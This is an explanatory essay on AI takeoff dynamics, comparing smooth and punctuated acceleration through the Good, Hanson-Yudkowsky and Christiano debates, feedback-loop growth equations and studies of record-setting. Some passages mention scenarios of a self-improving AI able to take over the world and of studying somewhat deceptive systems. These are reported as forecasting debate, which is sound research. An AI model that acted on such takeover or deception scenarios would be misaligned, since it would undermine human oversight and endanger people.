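# Preparing for technological takeoff when its date is unknown: smooth and punctuated models of acceleration

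## What takeoff, onset and a jump in progress mean

A technological takeoff is a period in which technological progress becomes much faster. Most of the current debate concerns a takeoff driven by artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems already write software and help to run experiments. If they came to do most of the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement could make the next one come sooner. Nobody knows when such a process would begin or whether it would continue. Governments, companies and research groups still have to decide what to prepare, and a measure that takes three years to put in place is of little use if the takeoff leaves only one year to act.

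The time available to prepare depends on the shape of the acceleration as well as its date. Under smooth acceleration, the pace of progress rises through many small steps. Under punctuated progress, long periods of little progress are followed by short clusters of large advances.

The onset of a takeoff is the date from which progress speeds up in a self-reinforcing way. A government that doubles its research budget also speeds up progress, but the pace levels off once the new laboratories are full. After an onset, each better system does part of the work on its successor, and that successor does a larger part of the work on the system after it. The generation time is how long one round of this loop takes, from a better system to the next system built with its help. If every round doubles capability and lasts six months, capability grows fourfold in a year. If each round lasts three months,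 capability grows sixteenfold, even though each system is still only twice as capable as the last. Some parts of a round are hard to shorten. For example, a data centre takes time to build no matter how capable its designer is.

### When, how fast and how smoothly

People often confuse three questions about a takeoff: when the onset comes, how fast progress is after it, and how smooth the path is. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, uses "timelines" for the arrival date of advanced AI and "takeoff speed" for the pace of what follows, and treats continuity as a question of how surprising the progress is. The answers can combine in any way. A forecaster may put the onset in 2045 and still expect the whole takeoff to last six months. A path with two eightfold advances ten years apart is jumpy but slow overall.

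Fast progress can also be smooth. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, programs that learn to produce images. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, and these improvements came quickly without any project leaping ahead.

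The usual terms blur the distinction between how fast a takeoff is and how smooth it is. "Slow takeoff" became common through the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who defined it by how fast world output doubles, and many writers now use it for any smooth takeoff. The forum writer Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objected that policymakers will take it as a claim about calendar time. Raemon weakly expects the smooth path to be quicker, because gains start compounding early if AI helps with AI research from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. "Hard takeoff" also combines separate claims, about speed, smoothness and the number of projects involved. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum that hosted much of this debate, defines it as a fast,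 abrupt and local increase in capability within minutes, days or months.

*More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (2020) distinguishes two senses of "fast", the steepness of the progress curve and the clock time that progress takes. A field moving at ten times its former pace has a steep curve, but whether people have ten years or ten weeks to prepare depends on how far the field still has to go. The essay also points out that a sudden jump may alarm people, though too late for them to act, while gradual change over a long period may let them get used to each new system and miss where the series is heading.

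### One 64-fold rise along three curves

Suppose a measure of AI capability rises 64-fold in 24 months, which is six doublings. On a steady curve, each doubling takes 4 months. On an accelerating curve, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so the first lasts about 7.1 months and the sixth about 1.8. On a stepped curve, capability stays flat until just after month 20, when it rises eightfold, and it rises eightfold again at month 24. The table gives capability as a multiple of its starting level.

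| Month | Steady | Accelerating | Stepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 32 | 17 | 1 |
| 22 | 45 | 30 | 8 |
| 24 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

An observer at month 12 would judge these three worlds very differently. On the steady curve, capability has grown 8-fold, and extending the line gives the right value for month 24. On the accelerating curve, it has grown a little under 4-fold. Extending the first year's average pace gives about 14-fold by month 24, which is too low by a factor of almost five. A careful observer might notice that the second doubling is going faster than the first (about 5.4 months against 7.1), but two doublings are little evidence, and ordinary measurement noise could hide the difference. On the stepped curve, the observer would correctly report a year of stagnation.

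At month 12, the steady curve therefore looks the most alarming and the stepped curve the least. But the stepped curve has the most growth still to come, at 64-fold, compared with about 17-fold on the accelerating curve and 8-fold on the steady one.

The three curves also differ in whether and when they have an onset. The steady curve has none within the 24 months, because a constant doubling time means rapid growth without acceleration. The accelerating curve has its onset at the start, when doublings begin to shorten. Some limit has to break this pattern before month 30, because an endless series of such doublings would otherwise fit in before then. On the stepped curve, the onset falls around month 20 if the first step helped to produce the second. If the steps were two unrelated discoveries that landed close together, there were two jumps and no onset. In the first weeks, it would be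 hard to tell which had happened.

### What "continuous" means here

Writers on takeoff often call smooth progress "continuous" and jumpy progress "discontinuous", which misleads readers who know the mathematical meanings. A mathematically continuous curve has no breaks, however steep it gets, and Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that even a hard takeoff can follow one. Yet even the most gradual real progress consists of separate improvements. For example, a 64-fold rise made of 1 percent gains takes about 418 of them, or one every 42 hours over 24 months. Each gain is a tiny break in the curve, but everyone in the debate would still call the path continuous. The two models differ in step size, which is how much one advance multiplies capability.

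*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines the term differently, as progress roughly in line with what people would have expected from past trends, with no single project suddenly pulling far ahead. The second condition can hold when the first does not. If a laboratory published a much better training method and every competitor adopted it within a month, the whole field would progress faster than its past trend suggested, but no laboratory would take the lead.

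*Continuity Assumptions* (2022) treats the difference between a true step in progress and a very steep slope as fundamental, because a slope includes intermediate systems. Researchers can study a system that is somewhat deceptive, or somewhat better than people at research, before they face one that is much more so. A commenter objected that a system that climbs from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours also passes through every level in between, but that this helps nobody. The author answered that the developer controls the training and could stop it partway if monitoring were fast enough.

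That answer works for a developer that is monitoring progress and willing to stop, but it is much less useful to anyone outside the company. A month-long climb looks gradual to an engineer watching it, but it is effectively a jump for a ministry that needs a year to act. Whether progress counts as a jump for practical purposes therefore depends partly on the lead time of the response, which is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work.

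### Where the ideas come from

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow as machines took over the problems of science. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its standard form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen within months.

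Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument is about what would follow if the machine were built, so it does not depend on when that happens. It leaves open how long each generation would take and whether lesser machines would speed up research before the ultraintelligent one arrived. Much of the later disagreement is about these two questions.

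The idea of long plateaus and short bursts comes from palaeontology. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Eldredge and Gould argued against the view that whole populations turn slowly and evenly into new species. That view had led palaeontologists to blame every break in a fossil sequence on missing evidence. Eldredge and Gould proposed that a new species develops rapidly in a small population isolated at the edge of its parent's range, and then changes little. "Rapidly" meant in a short time compared with the total lifetime of a species, so the development could still take very long by human standards. They conceded that fossils alone could not decide between the two views, and that their own expectations influenced what they saw as much as their opponents' did.

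Biologists have also had to separate smoothness from speed. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* distinguishes the mode of evolution from its tempo, and quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr on how gradualness is independent of rate. Only the pattern carries over to technology, because the evolution of isolated animal populations doesn't make a plateau in AI more or less likely.

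In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI in a series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is a sound-effect word for extremely rapid self-improvement. In *AI Go Foom* (2008), Hanson summarized the view he opposed, that a machine able to rewrite itself improves faster as it gets smarter, so a single computer might go within days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected this feedback loop either to fizzle out or to accelerate rapidly, because a gradual rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

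Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how large the steps in progress would be, and whether one project could outrun all the others. Hanson reasoned from earlier accelerations, such as farming and industry. Yudkowsky objected that grouping these with self-improving AI came close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson called the central issue "lumpiness". AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. He did not expect economic growth to stay at its present pace, and thought machine intelligence could make the economy double within months.

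### Jumps in invention, in adoption and in the measure

Eldredge and Gould argued that a sharp break in the fossils in a local column of rock usually marks the arrival of a species that evolved somewhere else. Gould had studied such a case among the land snails of Bermuda, where one subspecies died out and was replaced by another that had already been evolving separately around St George's Island. A geologist digging elsewhere in Bermuda would find a sudden change in the shells caused by migration. A missing layer of rock could produce a similar break even if the snails never changed suddenly.

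Breaks in the record of a technology need the same care, because they can have different causes. Some come from the invention itself, when a new method suddenly makes possible something nobody could do before. Even its inventors may be surprised. Others come from adoption. Suppose the cost of having an AI system do a task halves every year, from $400 to $200, $100 and then $50, while a person charges $60. Employers have no reason to switch at the first three prices, but nearly all of them have one at $50. Use of the system then jumps, although its price fell smoothly. The public also sees a jump when a company improves a system every week but releases it only once a year. In these last two cases, someone with access to the prices or the company's internal tests could have seen the jump coming.

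A jump can also come solely from how progress is measured. Take a task of 20 steps that earns credit only if every step is right. When reliability on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, success on the whole task rises from about 12 to about 82 percent. The same improvement can be described as a 10 percent gain in reliability per step, a nearly sevenfold gain in finished tasks or a tenfold fall in errors per step, and none of these descriptions is more correct than the others. Measures that start at zero must also leave zero at some point. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts distinguishes these starts from breaks in an existing trend, which it considers quite rare.

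How large a jump looks also depends on the horizontal axis. *Continuity Assumptions* notes that the jump for AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind, is much less pronounced when plotted against learning effort instead of time. Effort is the better axis for understanding how the programs got so good. Anyone who needs a response ready by a certain date has to use time, and the jump is still there on that axis.

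## The case that progress accelerates smoothly

Most people who expect a smooth takeoff also expect a dramatic one. Their case for smoothness is based on how companies compete over valuable technology and, more recently, on equations economists use to describe research.

### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. His reason was partly financial. If a company can raise the money to train a system that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker system that still transformed the world, and made huge profits for six months. One project can leap far ahead only if every other investor missed that chance.

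The step from chimpanzees to humans looks like a counterexample to smooth progress, because the two species have similar brains but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it. A trait under no pressure to improve can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise steadily.

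In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in an exchange of messages. Yudkowsky agreed that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology has close to 95 percent of the effect. He pointed out that no earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thought the human case showed that a small change to a brain can produce many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. And he compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently when each fission causes an average of 1.001 further fissions instead of 0.999.

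Bitcoin is a weak comparison because a currency is worth little until many people use it, whereas a company can profit from a coding assistant that nobody else has. The human case is stronger because it shows that a small change in design can have an enormous effect, but it doesn't show that engineers searching for useful systems would miss all the intermediate ones.

Christiano's main reply was about the moment when AI takes over the work of improving AI. Suppose human researchers can double the quality of AI systems in a year. AI systems help a little at first and then more, and they overtake the humans once they can also double quality in about a year. Christiano saw no reason why AI would jump from being slower than humans to doubling quality in ten seconds. After AI overtakes the humans, the whole field might take six months to double its research speed again, and then three months for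 the next doubling.

He did allow for one route to a sudden takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started. A long ban on automated research that ended overnight would be an example.

### A test in world output

Christiano also made his view testable by predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent today and 100 percent for a one-year doubling. If he is right, the world will see several years of growth far faster than any in modern experience before the fastest phase begins. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

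The economic record mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked estimates of past world output to see whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long, and found only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without ever having doubled within 24,000 years before, and it doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled within 4,000 years before. Even the Industrial Revolution counts as a slow takeoff by this standard. The oldest figures are very sparse, but one of the exceptions coincides with the start of farming, one of the closest precedents for a takeoff, so the record supports smoothness less strongly than a count of two exceptions suggests.

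A takeoff can pass the test and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, since the total then rises from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1 percent of human output. If human output stays flat, the total grows by about 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent in those four years, which nearly doubles it, and any growth in human output completes the doubling. But halfway through the four years, the economy is only about 10 percent larger than at the start. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the takeoff would fail the test, although AI output would grow just as smoothly.

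The test can also fail because of slow adoption. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep growth near 5 percent until AI was powerful enough to bypass them. He noted that designing a vaccine already takes about a day, so a system that does it in an hour would barely speed up vaccination. World output therefore depends on how fast societies adopt AI as well as how fast AI improves, and AI could improve smoothly for years with little effect on output.

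### Davidson's model of rising automation

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the researcher Tom Davidson built the smooth view into a large economic model. He ranked AI systems by "effective compute", the computing power used to train them, adjusted for software improvements. He then asked how long it would take to get from a system that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to one that could do all of them. He guessed that the second system would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as the first, most likely around 10,000 times.

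Two feedback loops speed up progress in Davidson's model. Impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI systems do a growing share of the research on software and chips. Davidson concluded that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to 100 percent in about three years, and that systems far better than people at nearly all mental work would follow within another year.

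His dates now look too late. He expected investors to recognise AI's potential around 2034 and AI to match human workers around 2043. But by 2026 the leading AI companies were already investing a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). His central mechanism, in which partial automation speeds up further automation, doesn't depend on those dates, and later models kept it.

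### The feedback equation

Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use a much smaller model. They consider software alone, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. The starting point is a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

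dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the team stays the same size, the software's percentage growth rate halves each time its quality doubles.

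The feedback enters through E. Once AI systems do all the research, Chan and colleagues set E = kA, where k is a constant, so that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. This is easy to justify if better software means cheaper software, since a company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If better software means more capable researchers instead, the authors have to assume that capability converts into an equivalent number of researchers at a fixed rate, which they call potentially questionable. Substituting kA for E gives

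dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

and dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of c · A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software quality therefore has two opposite effects. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the scarcity of new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and below 1 it fades.

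Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in their worked example, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 2.64 and divides it by about 2.01. The rate therefore rises by about 31 percent, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double the efficiency of training. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

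| Doublings | Months elapsed | Software quality | Growth rate relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 15.1 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 512 | 11 |

After about 17 months, progress is thus ten times faster than at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. The table includes no breakthroughs. Every doubling follows the same rule, yet the first three take more than ten months and the last three take about two.

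The workforce would also be large from the beginning. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a day's worth of human research, so they calculate that these computers could do the work of about 20 million full-time researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Allowing for error, the range is 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

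The equation also provides an answer to Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Take β = 1.01 again and let r rise from 0.99, just below the threshold, to 1.01, just above it. The growth rate goes from falling by about 0.7 percent with each doubling to rising by about 0.7 percent. The long-run outcomes are completely different, but nobody could tell the two cases apart for the first several doublings. A nuclear pile seems to change abruptly because each generation of fissions lasts a small fraction of a second, so thousands pass before an observer can react.

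### How well anyone knows r

The values in the example are averages of estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three fields of AI research. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 percent credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. If the statistical model is right, each interval should contain the true value with 90 percent probability. Two of the three include values at which automated research would fade. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and want companies and researchers to run experiments.

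Some possible errors make r look too high. Computing power grew quickly while software improved, so some gains that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from the added computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. In a takeoff driven by software alone, computing power would grow slowly or stay fixed, so r would be lower than the historical estimates.

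Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training and leave out later training and the tools that let a model act on a computer. They also treat a more capable researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius. Some errors could go either way. For example, Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the authors who have published in a field, which misses outside contributors if the field is defined too narrowly.

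The speed of the takeoff depends on λ as well as r. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although the usual version of the equation caps λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β were lower, so that r stayed at 1.39, progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the timing could vary, using a spread of values for r that matches the narrowest of the three intervals. Under that spread, r has a 74 percent chance of being above 1. If it is, the equation's growth rate becomes infinite at a finite date. The median time to that date is 17.3 months, but in 15 percent of these cases it is more than five years. The paper presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. Still,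 they show that even someone confident that automated research will accelerate should be much less confident about when it becomes very fast.

### Compute, data and work that people still do

The equation accounts for diminishing returns through β, but it leaves out several other frictions. The most disputed is limited compute. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may spend most of their time waiting to run those tests.

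Economists use a parameter called ρ (rho) to describe how well one input can replace another. At 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and below 0, a shortage of one limits output no matter how much there is of the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports that at ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and compute have equal weight, the formula's limit is 2^(1/0.2), or 32. At ρ = −0.5, the value Davidson used in 2023, the limit is only 4. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, yet its value could determine whether the feedback produces a moderate speed-up or an intelligence explosion.

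Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it reduces the compute needed for both by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and automated researchers might get better at this. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses simulations with compute held constant and concludes that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times faster than recently and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major change in methods.

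A shortage of data may slow some fields much more than others. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced this text by having models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This method suits AI research because an AI system can change some code, run it and check whether the result improved, whereas a biologist may have to wait weeks for an experiment. AI could therefore speed up its own development long before it speeds up medicine.

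Tasks that only people can do set another limit. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if machines do the rest instantly. Automating that last tenth would remove the limit all at once, which could cause a jump, but Christiano expected people to be adding only a modest amount by then, because companies would already have arranged the work around its slowest part. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and others that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will matter.

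The last friction is the time needed to train a leading model, which can be three months or more no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding ways to train the next one faster, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

### Growth without a vertical asymptote

As with the accelerating curve in the 64-fold example, an endless series of the doublings in the table would fit into a limited time, here about 19 months. The curve would then have a vertical asymptote, a date at which software quality becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the equation breaks down. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the conditions that such a curve requires.

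*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models progress as a series of separate steps instead of a continuous flow, because every round of the feedback loop takes time. If every round takes at least a month, a year contains at most twelve rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite no matter how large the gains become. Progress can have a vertical asymptote only if the time per round falls towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

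Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meet that condition because they add up to 4 years. But rounds of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit even though each round is shorter than the last. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the gain from each can be small and even diminishing, as long as capability still grows without limit.

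Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research. Better ways of training a model take months to develop, and a new method of making chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would start as a steady exponential at human speed, accelerate while automation shortened each generation, settle into a much faster exponential once generations stopped getting shorter, and then level off.

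Growth can also accelerate forever without an asymptote, staying finite at every date. Ord's example is an equation in which dA/dt is proportional to A · log(A), which lies between ordinary exponential growth and the feedback equation with r above 1. It could describe a population of AI researchers in which each researcher's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the population. Capability then squares over each fixed interval of time, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

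Li and colleagues found the same kind of growth when they added a delay to the equation of Chan and colleagues. In their version, research labour depends on the software that existed a fixed D months earlier, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on today's software. They proved that any fixed delay, however short, removes the vertical asymptote for every value of r. This is because the research workforce during the next D months depends only on software that already exists, so it is finite and can produce only finite progress. The same is true of each following period of D months. The result also holds in their version with randomly timed improvements. It doesn't cover a system in which some improvements feed back instantly, and Ord showed that a delay that shrank towards zero fast enough would bring the asymptote back.

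When r is above 1, the delayed equation still produces enormous growth. With a 3-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so quality is squared roughly twice a year. A 3-month delay would also matter early, because in the calculation by Chan and colleagues the third doubling begins about 8 months in and takes only 2.6 months, less time than many training runs need. Their 17-month figure leaves out such delays, so it is better read as the pace without bottlenecks than as a central forecast.

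A takeoff without an asymptote could still be hard to manage. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. If developers still needed three months to produce a new model, each model would be ahead of the last by what used to be 30 months of progress, even if the research behind it had advanced a little every day.

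## The case that progress stalls and then jumps

Two separate views lead people to expect a jump. Supporters of recurring punctuation think plateaus and bursts are the normal pattern of technology, so AI will go through more of them. Supporters of a single threshold think AI systems will at some point gain a decisive ability, such as doing AI theory, after which slow progress becomes extremely fast and stays fast. Evidence for one view is weak evidence for the other, because many past bursts would not show that AI has a threshold ahead of it, and a threshold that a civilisation crosses only once would not appear in the record of past bursts.

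### Breakthroughs and the refinements that follow them

The economic historian Joel Mokyr applied the palaeontologists' term to technology in *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (1990). He distinguished "macro inventions", radical breakthroughs such as the windmill or the printing press, from "micro inventions", small improvements to existing techniques. Mokyr shared the 2025 economics prize, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) summarises his explanation of why progress stalled before the Industrial Revolution. People knew little about why their techniques worked, so a breakthrough led to few refinements, and these soon brought diminishing returns without new ideas. Holland, Sweden and Italy had periods of growth before 1800 that died out.

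The Industrial Revolution ended this pattern of plateaus because scientists and craftsmen began to learn from each other. Growth of 1 to 2 percent a year has since become normal in rich countries. Mokyr's history therefore supports the punctuated model mainly where feedback between inventions is weak. AI systems that help build better AI systems would create more direct feedback than the exchange between scientists and craftsmen did.

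Progress within single industries still came in jumps, though. In 1990 Anderson and Tushman published a study of cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. A breakthrough began an "era of ferment", in which rival designs competed until one became the standard. Most of the technical progress came during these eras. The original breakthrough never became the standard design, so what looks like a single jump in hindsight was a series of competing designs.

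### Records in nine fields

The largest body of evidence that progress repeatedly stalls and then jumps comes from *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026). They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, put them in chronological order, and marked each attempt that beat all earlier ones as a record.

| Field | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
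| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
| Biomedical prediction contests | 70 | 15,529 |
| Data science contests (Kaggle) | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| Data science contests (TopCoder) | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on hard optimisation problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 racing speeds | 41 | 589,081 |
| Laboratory experiments on improving a wheel | 56 | 1,400 |

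Three regularities appeared in all nine datasets. One is that the waits between records are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long waits are far more common than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of success. In that case, waits of ten times the average would be about 150 times rarer than waits of five times the average. In Yin and Wang's fitted curves, a long wait is only four to eight times rarer than one half as long, so most attempts fall within a few long stalls.

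Another regularity is that real records accumulate faster than they would if attempts were random draws from a fixed pool, but more slowly than if every attempt had the same chance of beating the current best. With random draws, attempt number n has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the number of records grows roughly as ln n, the natural logarithm of n. With a constant chance, it grows in proportion to n. The model Yin and Wang propose gives n/ln n. Under that model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts would multiply the number of records by 7.5, compared with 1.3 for random draws and 10 for a constant chance.

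They also found that the more attempts a field has made since its last record, the more it will probably need before the next one. A field that has just set several records will probably set another soon.

These results measure when records occur, not how large they are. Any improvement counts as a record, so a burst could consist of ten gains of 0.1 percent each. The data are good evidence that advances cluster, but progress is punctuated only if the clustered advances are also large. The AI evidence is also thin, averaging only 27 attempts per task.

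### Why a stall predicts a longer stall

To explain the regularities, Yin and Wang treat each solution as a combination of many components, each scored between 0 and 1. A researcher can make a radical reset, which replaces every component with a new random version, or an incremental refinement, which starts from the best existing solution and replaces one component. When refining, the researcher tries new versions of that component until one is better, then moves on to the next component.

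Suppose the component being refined has a score of 0.5. Each new version has a 50 percent chance of beating it, so a record takes two attempts on average. If the score is 0.99, a record takes 100. The researcher can't see how close a component is to the best possible version, but a long run of failures suggests that it is very close. The chance that a stall of Q attempts lasts for at least w more is roughly

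Q / (Q + w)

After 100 failures, the next 100 attempts have a 50 percent chance of all failing, and the next 900 have a 10 percent chance. After 1,000 failures, the same odds apply to the next 1,000 and the next 9,000. Yin and Wang multiply this chance of continued failure by n/(n + w), the chance that no radical reset succeeds in the meantime. This factor matters only for waits about as long as the field's whole history.

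Bursts happen because the component after a difficult one is usually mediocre. The researcher improves it within a few attempts, then improves the next, and sets several records in a row before reaching another that is hard to beat. About one component in ten starts above 0.9 and needs more than 10 attempts, and about one in a hundred starts above 0.99 and needs more than 100. The longer a search goes on, the more of these rare, long stalls occur. The average wait therefore grows as ln n, so the number of records grows as n/ln n.

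This also explains why luck doesn't average out. In the data, the variance in the number of records grows roughly with the square of the average, so the typical gap between two similar fields stays a large share of the total. If records were independent, the variance would be no larger than the average, and a field with 100 expected records would typically land within about 10 of that. In the model, going from a thousand to a million attempts reduces the gap's share of the total by only about 30 percent, compared with about 95 percent if records were independent. An early stall can leave one field far behind another that started with the same prospects.

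The model includes two kinds of innovation, resets and refinements, but its main predictions are the same for any mix that includes some refinements, even one with no resets. A good match with the data is therefore not evidence that radical breakthroughs cause the bursts.

### Plateaus measured in attempts and in years

Yin and Wang measure time in attempts rather than months. If a field makes 50 attempts a week, a stall of 10,000 attempts lasts almost four years. If automated researchers made 5,000 a week, the same stall would last two weeks. As the rate of attempts rose, plateaus could become too short to notice, and progress that stalls and jumps when plotted against attempts would look smooth when plotted against time. This can happen only where attempts are quick or researchers can make many at once. The effect would be weaker in the search for a new superconductor, because someone has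 to make and measure each candidate.

The pace also depends on who can see the best solution. In the contests on optimisation problems, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see each other's solutions as when they couldn't. In closed data science contests, the chance of setting another record fell roughly as 1/ln n for the current record holder and 1/n for everyone else. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, that is a fall of 25 percent for the leader and 90 percent for the others. Yin and Wang expect the same in AI, where a company that keeps its best model private can go on refining it while its rivals depend on rarer leaps. Outsiders could then see a plateau while the leading company was still advancing.

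*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracks the best products on sale over calendar time, using 1.74 million records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. It covers 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and defines a substantial advance as a rise of more than 26 percent between observed years. Of 63 unbroken runs of such advances, 49 lasted a single observed year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first gain made up 79 percent of the total gain on average.

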